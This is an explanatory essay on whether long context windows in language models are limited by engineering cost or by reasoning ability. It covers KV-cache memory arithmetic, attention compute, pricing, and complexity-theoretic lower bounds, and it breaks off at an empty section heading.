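# Long Context in Language Models: Engineering Cost or a Limit on Reasoning

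## What a context window is, and the claim that lengthening it is engineering

A language model's context window is the largest amount of text it can process in one request. The user's question, any attached documents, the conversation so far, and the answer as the model writes it must all fit inside the window. Text outside the window has no effect on the answer.

Developers measure the window in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, on average about three quarters of an English word. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that the 100,000-token window its model Claude then had was about 75,000 words, or a short book. Google equates a million tokens with 1,500 pages of text or 30,000 lines of code, according to *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*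 (Simons, 2026).

Context windows have grown from a few dozen tokens at most in early language models to 4,000, then 128,000, a million and even ten million, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Some developers expect this growth to continue as long as someone pays for it. Their critics point to models that accept a million tokens but perform worse with that many than with a few thousand.

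### How a model uses the text in its window

To produce the next token, a model uses attention to combine information from the tokens it already has. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, gives closer matches larger weights, and mixes the earlier tokens' values in proportion to those weights. In "Maria put the cake in the oven and forgot it", a well-trained model gives "cake" a large weight when it reaches "it". The model runs many such comparisons in parallel and repeats the whole operation through dozens of layers.

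Dense attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the comparisons. Sparse attention compares each token with only a chosen subset of earlier tokens. In both, comparing tokens does not by itself establish word order, so models also use a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the input.

A token's keys and values stay the same when more text follows it, so the systems that run models store them instead of recomputing them at every step. This store, the KV cache, grows with each token and has to sit in fast memory while the model works. The AI company Magic calculated in *100M Token Context Windows* that a 100-million-token cache for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would fill the memory of 638 Nvidia H100 chips for a single user.

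Much of the dispute depends on the difference between training a model and serving it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users. A developer can use different text lengths at the two stages. In pre-training, a model first learns to predict the next token from a huge body of text. Liu and colleagues report that the texts in standard pre-training data are usually limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and they note that long documents are rare on the web. A developer can still stretch the position encoding of a model trained on such text so that it accepts much longer inputs.

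Long windows also matter for people who never upload a book. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps go in the same window as the question. A hard problem can use up a lot of room even if the question is one line long.

### Three kinds of test

RULER, a widely used benchmark for long inputs, has thirteen tasks. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, list their four categories as retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. The last of these mixes the other skills with ordinary reading comprehension. The other three are easy to picture from the examples that the blogger nrehiew gives in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*:

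- Retrieval: somewhere in a long pile of essays stands the line "The special magic number for XXX is 12345", and the model has to supply the number.
- Multi-hop: the input contains x1 = 123, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2, far apart, and the model has to follow the chain.
- Aggregation: the input is a very long list of words, and the model has to name the most common one.

These tasks make quite different demands. In the retrieval example, the question contains the words to match, "magic number" and "XXX", and nothing else in the essays looks like them, so one good match is enough. In the multi-hop example, the model learns what to look for next only after it finds the previous link, so missing any link stops the search. In the aggregation example, no single passage contains the answer, and a model that skips a tenth of the list may name the wrong word. Testers can make any of these tasks harder by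 adding distractors, text that resembles the sought information but is not it.

### Amodei's argument

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when an AI system would learn a job over months, as Patel's own video editors had learned his tastes. Amodei mentioned longer context as one of several routes. (Whether it could really stand in for learning on the job is a separate question, and he made no firm claim that it could.) The transcript, which Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, contains an argument that runs roughly like this:

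1. Nothing prevents longer contexts from working.
2. To get them, a developer has to train at longer contexts and then learn to serve them.
3. Serving is hard because the system must keep the entire KV cache and juggle memory across its chips.
4. When a developer trains at a short length and serves at a long one, quality may fall. That could explain the degradation people report.
5. Training at length and serving at length are both engineering problems, and Anthropic is working on them.

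Amodei uses "engineering" in contrast to research, where nobody yet knows what method will work. An engineering problem has a known method, and solving it takes money, chips and effort. He can therefore accept that long windows are expensive and awkward, and that current ones work badly, without contradicting his claim.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, which is also where he hedged most. He said that "maybe" such a mismatch produces the degradation, and that a company might still offer the longer window because it is better than nothing. He did not say what context length Anthropic trains at, or whether the company had seen the losses disappear after training at longer lengths. He also admitted that he no longer followed the memory details as closely as he had in the days of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Anthropic sells access to long windows and can run experiments that outsiders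 cannot, so his confidence might rest on good private evidence or on commercial optimism. We can't tell which from the interview.

The mechanism is plausible. nrehiew makes the same point with an extreme case, arguing that a model trained on 4,000-token sequences but accepting a million tokens is unlikely to reach its whole window. In training, none of its tokens had anything more than 4,000 tokens back to attend to, so it had no training in using text at that distance. Training on longer sequences would presumably let the model reach distant text, but it might not reason over all of it as well as it does over a page.

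Amodei had made a stronger version of the claim the previous summer on the Big Technology Podcast. He told its host, Alex Kantrowitz, that there was no reason the context could not already be 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). "It's really inference support", he said. At three quarters of a word per token, 100 million words is about 133 million tokens, over a hundred times the million-token windows on sale.

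Early in the interview with Patel, Amodei repeated the claim that inference is the only obstacle to longer context. If so, an existing model could make good use of 100 million words as soon as somebody paid for the memory. Later in the conversation, he added that the model would also have to be trained at greater length. This later claim is more modest and easier to defend, and it undercuts the first. If short training causes the degradation, more memory alone will not produce a useful 100-million-word window.

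Amodei also gave Kantrowitz a more general reason for optimism. Two years earlier, he said, reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle, but models overcame it through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful answers. He was talking about a model's ability to keep learning after release, though the argument also applies to context length. It is fairly weak evidence. Overcoming one apparent obstacle through training makes it more likely that the next can be overcome the same way, but that still has to be checked.

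### Patel's objection

Patel replied that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, but had stayed in roughly the same range in the two years or so since. Patel added that people who use much longer inputs report that the model gets worse at considering all of the text.

The first observation doesn't match what makers advertise. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a technical report from Chroma, lists context windows of a million tokens for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, a million for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and ten million for Meta's Llama 4. Growth has continued at smaller companies. The startup Mirendil (2026) gives ten million tokens for its model Fern, and Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announces a window of four million.

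Patel's point still partly holds. Claude Fable 5.2 is among the strongest models on the market, and according to EconoTimes (2026), a cloud provider lists it at one million tokens, a length Google reached almost three years earlier. But a plateau fits both views. A company might stop at a million tokens because customers won't pay for more memory, or because the model stops being useful at longer lengths.

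User reports are also weak evidence. Simons describes people who complained that Gemini chats forgot things long before the advertised million tokens, and attributes this to the difference between the model's context window and the chat's. If a chat application passes only part of a long conversation to the model, the model's failure to recall the rest doesn't show how well it handles long input. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem with controlled tests. They kept the tasks deliberately simple and varied only the length of the input, and performance still fell as the input grew. This supports Patel's second observation much better than user reports do.

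Patel also asked a third question, but dropped it before Amodei could answer: whether the same amount of computation covers fewer texts when the texts are longer. This may be his most awkward question. If so, training on longer texts leaves less computation for everything else, including the variety of examples from which a model learns to generalise. A developer could then know how to train a ten-million-token model and sensibly decline, because the model would be worse at everything shorter.

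### Three claims behind one number

Amodei and Patel were partly talking past each other, because "a context of N tokens" can mean three things:

1. The model accepts N tokens.
2. The model can find things anywhere in N tokens.
3. The model reasons over N tokens as well as it reasons over a short text.

An advertised context window shows only that the model accepts inputs of that length, which requires enough memory and a position encoding that extends that far. Mai and Attia warn that supporting long inputs is not the same as handling them well, and note that earlier long-context models failed even simple retrieval tests.

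Retrieval tests check whether a model can find information in a long input, but not whether it can reason about what it finds. Subquadratic acknowledges that finding information "is only part of the challenge", even though it has every reason to advertise retrieval scores. As a useful control for testing reasoning, nrehiew proposes putting only the relevant parts of the long input in a fresh request and asking the same question. If the model answers correctly there but fails on the full input, the added length hurt its performance. If it fails both times, the question was too hard for it even without the added length.

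Comparisons of this sort yield an effective context length, the input length up to which a model still performs a task about as well as on short input. To estimate it, nrehiew built LongCodeEdit, which gives a model a long series of Python functions and asks it to find and repair the one with planted bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 maintained their performance up to 128,000 tokens, the longest input tested. xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which has an advertised window of two million tokens, did so only up to somewhere between 32,000 and 64,000. The exact rankings are rough because the test used only 20 samples at each length, and newer models have since replaced all of these. But a gap of thirty times or more between advertised and effective length is too large to be sampling noise. Effective length also depends on the task as much as on the model, so the same model could have a long one for retrieval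 and a short one for aggregation.

Amodei's remark about 100 million words is most convincing as a claim about how much text a model could accept. His hopes for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its input with no change to its weights, also depend on the model being able to reason over that text, which is what Patel doubted. A startup's announcement of a ten-million-token window therefore does little to answer Patel, and a poor score on an aggregation test does not show that windows have stopped growing.

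### What would count as a deeper limit

A proven lower bound would be one kind of evidence against Amodei's claim. Such a theorem would show that any model of a certain kind needs at least a certain amount of computation or memory for a task as the input grows, or cannot do the task at all. Training cannot remove such a bound, but how much it weakens the claim depends on what it covers. If the theorem shows only that the task needs more computation or memory, a developer may be willing to provide it. A theorem about what a model can compute in a single pass could be more damaging, but might not apply to a reasoning model that writes out thousands of intermediate steps.

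If the degradation persisted after training at length, that would be strong evidence against Amodei's explanation of it. Researchers could test this by training a model on sequences of N tokens, serving it at N tokens, and comparing its answers with those it gives when the same question comes with only the relevant text. If the degradation remained, the mismatch between training and serving was not its whole cause. The result would need careful interpretation, because models can be trained at length to different degrees. Much long text can be predicted well from the last few paragraphs, so a model might process million-token sequences and get little practice at using the distant text. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select training texts for their long-range dependencies. If the degradation shrank as such training improved, that would favour Amodei's explanation even if some degradation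 remained. If it persisted undiminished through several rounds of better data, he would find that hard to explain.

The remaining possibility is a failure that persists no matter how much money is spent. Suppose a developer gives a model dense attention over the whole input, keeps the full KV cache, and lets it write as many reasoning tokens as it can use. If the model still does worse than on the short version of the task, better serving will not fix the problem. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment at a million tokens, so they have to rely on weaker comparisons, such as whether a model's more expensive settings narrow the gap. A high price alone is not a deeper limit, since Amodei's argument already allows for one.

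## What longer inputs cost in computation and memory

Amodei concedes that long context is expensive. For a model with dense attention, anyone can use its published dimensions to calculate how much computation and memory a long input needs, without running the model. Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta released its weights and described its design.

### How the costs grow

A model does nearly all its work in multiply-adds, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. To compare one token's query with another token's key, each of the model's attention heads multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products. Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads working in parallel, and each head's lists hold 128 numbers, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Comparing one pair of tokens therefore takes 128 ×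 128 = 16,384 multiply-adds per layer, and mixing in the earlier token's values takes another 16,384. The model's hidden size, the count of numbers that represent each token as it passes from layer to layer, is also 16,384.

Let D be the hidden size, L the number of layers and n the number of tokens. When the model generates a new token after n others, it compares the new token with all of them, which takes 2 × n × D × L multiply-adds. Reading an input of n tokens takes more, because the model does this for every token in it. Each token has about n/2 tokens before it on average, so the total is about n² × D × L.

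The third cost is the KV cache, which holds a fixed amount per token and so grows in proportion to n.

If the input becomes ten times as long, the model needs ten times the memory for its cache and ten times the attention work for each token it writes. Processing the input takes a hundred times the attention work.

### The cache of one large model

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and in each layer it keeps 8 sets of keys and values per token, with 128 numbers in each list. *100M Token Context Windows* assumes 2 bytes per number. Doubling once more, because there is both a key and a value, gives

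126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token,

or about half a megabyte for three quarters of a word. A million tokens take up 516 gigabytes and 100 million take up 52 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache for 100 million tokens fills about 645 of them. Magic's figure of 638 comes from the same calculation, with the total cut to 51 terabytes before the division. For Amodei's 100 million words, or 133 million tokens, the cache would fill about 860 chips, and all of them would be serving one user.

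The model's weights also take about 810 gigabytes of memory at 2 bytes per weight, but all users share them. Nobody else can use the cache of a private conversation. The 516 gigabytes that hold one user's million tokens could instead hold the caches of a hundred users with 10,000 tokens each.

For each token a model writes, the chips must load all the weights and the whole cache from memory, as the chip startup MatX explains. When a company answers many users at once, one load of the weights serves them all, but each user adds another cache to load.

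MatX's chief executive, Reiner Pope, went through this arithmetic in a 2026 interview with Patel. The accompanying *Reiner Pope* study cards give the time for one step as the larger of the time to do the computation and the time to move weights and caches out of memory. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, when a model reads its input, computation is the bottleneck for attention once the text is longer than about 240 tokens. When it writes, memory speed is always the bottleneck. Faster arithmetic would therefore help with reading long documents but do little for writing long answers.

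### When attention overtakes the rest of the network

Besides computing attention between tokens, each layer passes every token through large blocks of weights, and each weight takes part in roughly one multiply-add per token. The work per token doesn't depend on the input's length. In Llama 3.1 405B, it comes to about 405 billion multiply-adds per token, or 3.2 billion per layer.

When the model reads n tokens, attention takes an average of n × D multiply-adds per token in each layer, where D is the hidden size. At n ≈ 196,000, with D = 16,384, this equals the 3.2 billion multiply-adds per layer that a token needs regardless of input length, so reading a token takes twice as much computation as it would in a very short input. When the model writes, the two are equal at about 98,000 tokens, because each new token attends to all n tokens before it rather than an average of half.

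| Input length | KV cache | H100 chips needed to hold it | Attention work in reading, relative to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 5 GB | 1, mostly empty | 5% |
| 200,000 tokens | 103 GB | 2 | about equal |
| 1 million tokens | 516 GB | 7 | 5 times |
| 10 million tokens | 5.2 TB | 65 | 51 times |
| 100 million tokens | 52 TB | 645 | 510 times |

How To Scale Your Model gives a quicker rule, in which attention starts to dominate computation when the input length in tokens reaches eight times the hidden size. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 131,000 tokens. This figure is lower mainly because the rule counts comparisons between every pair of tokens, while a language model compares each token only with earlier ones. For a smaller model, Google's Gemma 27B, the textbook puts the crossover at around 32,000 tokens. It concludes that for large models the quadratic growth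 of attention "is not actually a huge obstacle to longer context training". That seems right for a model like Llama at 100,000 tokens, where attention increases computation by about half, but it is much harder to defend at ten million.

The crossover also depends on the kind of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, typically two. The model can therefore have a huge number of weights but use only a small share of them for each token. This doesn't reduce the computation for attention, since each token still has to be compared with all the earlier ones. If a model had Llama's layers, hidden size and total weights, but used only a tenth of the weights per token, its crossover would fall from 196,000 tokens to about 20,000. At a million tokens, attention would take fifty times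 as much computation as everything else. The model would still need less computation than Llama at every length, but the quadratic term would become noticeable at much shorter lengths.

All of these figures would be the same for a model that made no use of the distant text. Attention computes a weight for every earlier token, and the multiplications take the same amount of computation whether the weight is large or nearly zero. The figures therefore measure the computation and memory a given length requires, but a customer can't tell from them whether a model that has read a million tokens will reason over all that text or answer from the last few pages.

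### Saving money while comparing the same tokens

Developers have found several ways to reduce these costs without changing which tokens the model compares. In principle, these methods shouldn't make the model worse at using distant text.

Llama's figures already include one of these savings. Its 128 query heads share only 8 sets of keys and values, with 16 heads using each set. If every head had its own set, the cache would be sixteen times larger, and a million tokens would need 8.3 terabytes and more than a hundred H100s instead of seven. Sharing reduces the cache's size and the time needed to load it, but not the number of comparisons, because all 128 query heads still go through the whole text.

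Another approach is to compress the cache. The crudest way is to store each number in one byte instead of two, which halves the cache. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with multi-head latent attention. The model stores one short list of numbers for each token and uses its weights to expand the list into keys and values when they are needed. This takes some extra computation, and the model has to learn the compression during training.

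FlashAttention solves a different memory problem by avoiding the need to store all the attention scores at once. A model turns these scores into weights that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The obvious method is to write out all the scores first, but for a million tokens that would be a trillion scores for each head in each layer, or two terabytes at 2 bytes each.

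How To Scale Your Model describes how to avoid writing out the table, an idea it traces to a 2021 paper by Rabe and colleagues and the 2022 FlashAttention paper by Dao and colleagues:

1. Take the keys and values one chunk at a time.
2. For each query, keep three running results: the highest score so far, the sum of the exponentials so far, and the mixture of values so far.
3. When a new chunk contains a higher score, rescale the old results to match it and add the new ones.
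4. After the last chunk, the running mixture is the same as the one the full table would have given.

FlashAttention removes one reason long inputs used to be impossible, because the memory for attention scores no longer grows with the square of the input length. The number of multiply-adds does not change, so computation still grows quadratically.

A developer can also split a long text across many chips. In ring attention, each chip holds one stretch of the text and passes its keys and values to the next chip, until the chips have computed attention between every stretch and all earlier ones. Splitting the text shortens the wait and allows a model to process a text too long for any single chip to hold. It doesn't reduce the total computation, and the chips spend extra time sending data to each other.

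Probably the most useful way to reduce computation in practice is to keep the cache after the model has answered. When someone asks a second question about the same document, the company can load the stored keys and values instead of repeating the quadratic computation of reading the document. Programming agents depend on this because they send their whole working history back to the model at every step. The model still attends to the entire cache for each token it writes, so the computation per token still grows linearly with the length of the context.

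Unlike these methods, sparse and linear attention change the number of comparisons, and they may also change how well a model reasons. Mathematicians have tried to determine by proof whether any method could compute the exact result of dense attention with substantially less work.

### Training on long texts

By the same arithmetic, a given amount of computation covers less text when the texts are longer, which answers the question Patel dropped before Amodei could reply.

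Meta trained the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This agrees with the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, which *How To Scale Your Model* derives. The rule counts a multiply-add as two operations and multiplies by three because training takes three times as much work as reading. The extra work comes from going backwards through the layers after each prediction to calculate how each weight should change.

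The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another. Meta could ignore it because the main training used sequences of 8,000 tokens, where these comparisons add only about 4 percent. On sequences of a million tokens, training would take nearly six times as much computation per token. With the same total computation, Meta could have trained on only about 2.7 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. The number of separate sequences would have fallen much further, from about 1.9 billion to 2.7 million. The training data would have been far less varied, which is the concern Patel's question raises.

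Developers don't have to train a model at full length from the beginning. After its main training run, Meta continued with a shorter stage that extended the model's window to 128,000 tokens. At that length, each token takes about 60 percent more computation. If such a stage covers 5 percent of all the tokens, it adds only 3 percent to the total bill. The same stage at a million tokens would add about a quarter. These sums are large but not prohibitive for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. Patel's worry is therefore serious only if a model needs a lot of training at full length before it can use the whole window, and these figures don't show how much it needs.

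Memory is also a bigger problem in training than in serving, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model calculates that, for a model with 64 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, keeping all of these results for 4 million tokens would take 84 terabytes. Developers usually store only some of them and recompute the rest. With short texts, they can also divide the 4 million tokens into hundreds of independent pieces, each of which fits on a small group of chips. A single text of a million tokens can't be divided so easily, because tokens at the end have to attend to tokens at the beginning.

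In reinforcement learning, adding chips can't fully remove the wait for long attempts at a task, because the model writes each attempt one token after another. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens take almost three hours. A company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many attempts at once, but each would still take nearly as long.

The research group Epoch AI considers this a fundamental bottleneck for training on long tasks. It quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who said that experiments are easy to repeat when models answer at once and "much harder when they take three hours to respond". He added that researchers can run some experiments in parallel but often need one result before they can decide what to try next. Models also succeed less often at long tasks, so developers need more attempts to find a success to reward, and each attempt is long.

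The time experiments take fits Amodei's account less well than the other costs do, because a company can't pay to have a week-long experiment finish in an hour. But it affects how quickly long-context models improve, not how good they can eventually become.

### What the makers charge

Customers pay by the token, and most model makers publish their rates. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and Google Cloud's price list, which gives the Gemini 4 rate that took effect on December 1, 2026.

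| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Rates for long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | no surcharge |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | above 272,000 tokens: $20, $2 and $75 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | none listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $0.20 | $12 | above 200,000 tokens: $4, $0.40 and $18 |

OpenAI applies its higher rates to the whole request once it exceeds the length threshold. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 in input charges, and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. OpenAI also doubles the input price this way for its cheaper GPT-6 models.

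In 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, or $6 if the request exceeded 200,000 tokens. It has since dropped the surcharge, and its *Pricing* page lists the same per-token price for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000.

Patel and Pope spent part of their interview inferring costs from these prices. The old surcharges fit the arithmetic for a model like Llama surprisingly well, since reading costs twice as much per token at about 200,000 tokens, where Google and Anthropic doubled their prices. The match might be a coincidence, as neither company publishes the dimensions of its models.

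The flat prices don't match these computing needs. With dense attention, Llama would need more than five times as much computation per token for the 900,000-token request as for the 9,000-token one. Anthropic may have found a cheaper form of attention, or it may be charging the people who send short requests a little more to cover the few who send long ones. Its profit margins may also be large enough to absorb the difference. Any of these would make long context a manageable expense for Anthropic, which is roughly what Amodei claimed, but the price list isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

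The price of cached input has fallen faster than any other. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, for a model released in June 2026, lists $1 per million cached tokens. Fable 5.1 cut this to $0.25 and Fable 5.2 to $0.20, while the price of ordinary input fell only from $10 to $8. Suppose an agent sends a history of 900,000 tokens to Fable 5.2 a hundred times. Without caching, the input would cost $720. With caching, the first request would cost $9, because Anthropic charges 25% more than the ordinary input price to store text for five minutes, and the other 99 would cost about $18 in total.

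Google also charges $4.50 per hour to store a million cached tokens for its third-generation Pro model, on top of the charge for using them. At that rate, storing Amodei's 100 million words would cost $600 an hour before anyone asked a question. Someone who wanted an assistant with a lifetime of memory would presumably want cheaper storage than a KV cache.

### The ten-million-token Gemini

When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, it released a window of 128,000 tokens to the public and one of a million to a limited group of testers. It also reported promising research results at ten million tokens, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *15th February 2024*. Google never put the ten-million-token version on sale, a decision Epoch AI attributes to high costs.

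Gemini 1.5 was a mixture-of-experts model, and in such models attention overtakes the rest of the computation at relatively short input lengths. Google has not disclosed the model's dimensions, but if its attention was dense, going from one million tokens to ten million would have multiplied the comparisons between tokens by a hundred and the size of the cache by ten. In a model with Llama's dimensions, the cache for ten million tokens would have filled the memory of 65 H100s for each user.

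The episode is good evidence that price can lead a company to advertise a shorter window than the longest one it has working in the laboratory. Price could also explain Patel's apparent plateau in window lengths. The episode is weaker evidence for Amodei's larger claim, because a model that is too expensive at ten million tokens may also reason poorly over them. Google kept the model off the market, so its customers could not test this.

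## What mathematical results say about attention over long inputs

Some theorems about attention concern how much computation it requires, and others concern what a model could not do with a long input even if computation were unlimited. How far each theorem applies to real models depends on its assumptions.

### The search for a faster method

The number of comparisons in dense attention grows with n², where n is the input length, but the input and output grow only in proportion to n, so a faster method might exist. For example, sorting a list by comparing every pair of items takes about n² steps, but good sorting methods need only about n log n.

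*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that no "truly subquadratic" method can compute attention accurately, provided that a conjecture about logical formulas holds. A truly subquadratic method takes at most n^(2−δ) steps on an input of n tokens, for some fixed δ above zero. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Josh Alman and Zhao Song, 2023) proves a sharper version of this result.

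The conjecture is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, or SETH. It concerns the k-SAT problem, which starts with a formula made of v true-or-false variables. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining at most k variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Trying every setting takes 2^v attempts. If SETH is true, no algorithm can do much better when k is large. More precisely, for every ε above zero there is a clause size k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)v) steps.

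The link from formulas to long lists runs like this:

1. Split the variables into two halves. Each half has n = 2^(v/2) possible settings.
2. Turn each setting into a row of 0s and 1s, one for each clause. Write 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Two settings, one from each half, satisfy the whole formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both rows. Finding such a pair is the orthogonal vectors problem.
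4. If an algorithm found the pair in n^(2−δ) steps, it would solve the formula in 2^((1−δ/2)v) steps, and SETH would be false.

*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alman and Song connected attention to a closely related problem: given two sets of n binary vectors, find a pair, one from each set, that differs in nearly the fewest places. One set is turned into queries and the other into keys in such a way that closer vectors get higher scores. Because weights grow exponentially with scores, a close match can outweigh all the other keys for its query, and the resulting average then reveals the match. A truly subquadratic method for attention would therefore find the pair faster than SETH allows.

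The original theorem ruled out only extremely accurate subquadratic methods. Haverbeck and colleagues extended the result to very rough approximations. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, a program can ignore the input, always answer 1/2, and never be off by more than 1/2. They proved that no truly subquadratic method can guarantee a smaller error on every input. Even if the KV cache is processed in advance, the work for each new token can't fall far below n.

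### SETH is false, and the bound mostly survives

Haverbeck and colleagues published in September 2026. In early October, Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted two related conjectures, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. OpenAI refuted SETH, a separate claim, about three weeks later with an algorithm that solves k-SAT with v variables in roughly 2^(v log log v/√log v) steps. For large enough v, this is fewer than 2^(cv) steps for every constant c above zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model found a second refutation, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and by late November there was also a much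 simpler proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

So the lower bounds for attention, as first stated, start from a false premise. They can still rest on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, that the search takes close to n² steps, because the four steps above run in one direction only. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give one for k-SAT, but a fast algorithm for k-SAT doesn't give one for orthogonal vectors. The conjecture is still open, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) points out that the new algorithms have no known consequence for it. EPFL's course *Fine-Grained and Parameterized Complexity* taught in 2021 that this might happen, and that bounds resting directly on orthogonal vectors were safer.

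The bounds for attention can also be based on the orthogonal vectors problem. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, state the result of Duman Keles and colleagues directly in terms of that problem. Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams proved in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (2019) that the closest-pair problem behind Alman and Song's theorem has a truly subquadratic algorithm if and only if orthogonal vectors has one.

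The conjecture has nevertheless lost its best support, and theorists are looking for a replacement. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a new assumption about satisfiability. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) defend an older and weaker hypothesis, that 3-SAT has no algorithm taking 2^(v^(1−ε)) steps. This hypothesis seems too weak to support the conjecture, because a truly subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors would solve formulas in 2^((1−δ/2)v) steps, far too slowly to contradict it. The firmest evidence is Chukhin's proof, which needs no hypothesis, that circuits of AND and OR gates with any fixed number of layers need close to n² gates for orthogonal vectors. General computers can do things that such circuits can't, so the proof makes the conjecture more believable but doesn't settle it.

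This matters less for a developer's bill than it might seem. If someone broke the orthogonal vectors conjecture as narrowly as Alman and Vassilevska Williams broke the one about three numbers, with an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2, the saving at a million tokens would be about 1 percent, even if the new method had no overhead. The overhead can be enormous. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

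### What gets around the cost bound

Quadratic cost is easiest to avoid when the query and key vectors are short. Huang and Chen improve on *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) with a method for vectors with a fixed number d of entries. For n tokens, it takes n^(2−2/(k+1)) steps, ignoring smaller factors, where k is d/2 rounded down. With two or three entries, that is nearly proportional to n. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 entries per head, so k is 64 and the exponent is about 1.97. At a million tokens, this would save about a third of the work, but the ignored factors depend on d and would probably outweigh the saving.

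Changing the attention formula can also reduce computation. Duman Keles and colleagues showed that attention takes time linear in the input length if a polynomial replaces the exponential in the score. But the model then computes a different function, and there is no guarantee that it reasons equally well.

Most practical methods take a third approach and rely on the text being ordinary. The lower bounds apply to the worst possible input, which may look nothing like what users send. Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that a fast approximation has to exploit structure in its input, and ordinary documents may well have that structure. Whether models built this way reason as well as dense ones has to be measured.

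These results do not limit what a dense model can do. If the conjecture holds, developers must either keep using roughly n² computation, as they do now, or accept a method that makes errors on some inputs.

### What a fixed-size memory can hold

The second result does not rely on an unproven conjecture. A dense model's KV cache grows with each token. Some more efficient models instead keep a fixed-size state, update it as they process each token, and discard the text.

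If the model's state has S bits, it can take 2^S different values. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, there are 2^(17n) possible texts of n tokens. Once 17n is larger than S, at least two texts must leave the model in the same state, and it can't distinguish them afterwards. If it has to repeat its input word for word, it will get at least one of them wrong. A one-megabyte state (8 million bits) reaches this limit at about 470,000 random tokens, and each token after that divides the best possible chance of a perfect copy by 131,072. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) turns this counting argument into a theorem about copying.

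The argument holds however a model is trained, but the limit it sets is very loose. A million random tokens fit in 2.1 megabytes, while Llama's KV cache uses 516 gigabytes for the same tokens, about 240,000 times as much. Ordinary prose is far more predictable and would take less space. A fixed state of a few gigabytes could therefore, in principle, hold a very long book. The hard part is learning to compress the book into that state and retrieve information from it.

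Many tasks need much less memory than copying does:

- If the question comes before the text, the model only has to watch for the answer. To catch "the special magic number" as it goes by, it needs room for one number.
- A running total, a maximum or a count of one word takes a few dozen bits at any realistic length.
- To find the most common word, a model needs a counter for each different word, and a long text has far fewer different words than words.

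Whether the question comes before or after the text matters more than the text's length. If the question comes last and could be about any token, the model has to keep almost all of the text. An agent has the same problem when it replaces its working history with a summary. It loses whatever the summary omits unless it has a copy elsewhere.

For models with a fixed state, this is a real limit on long inputs. A dense model escapes it by paying for its cache.

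### Picking one token out of a million

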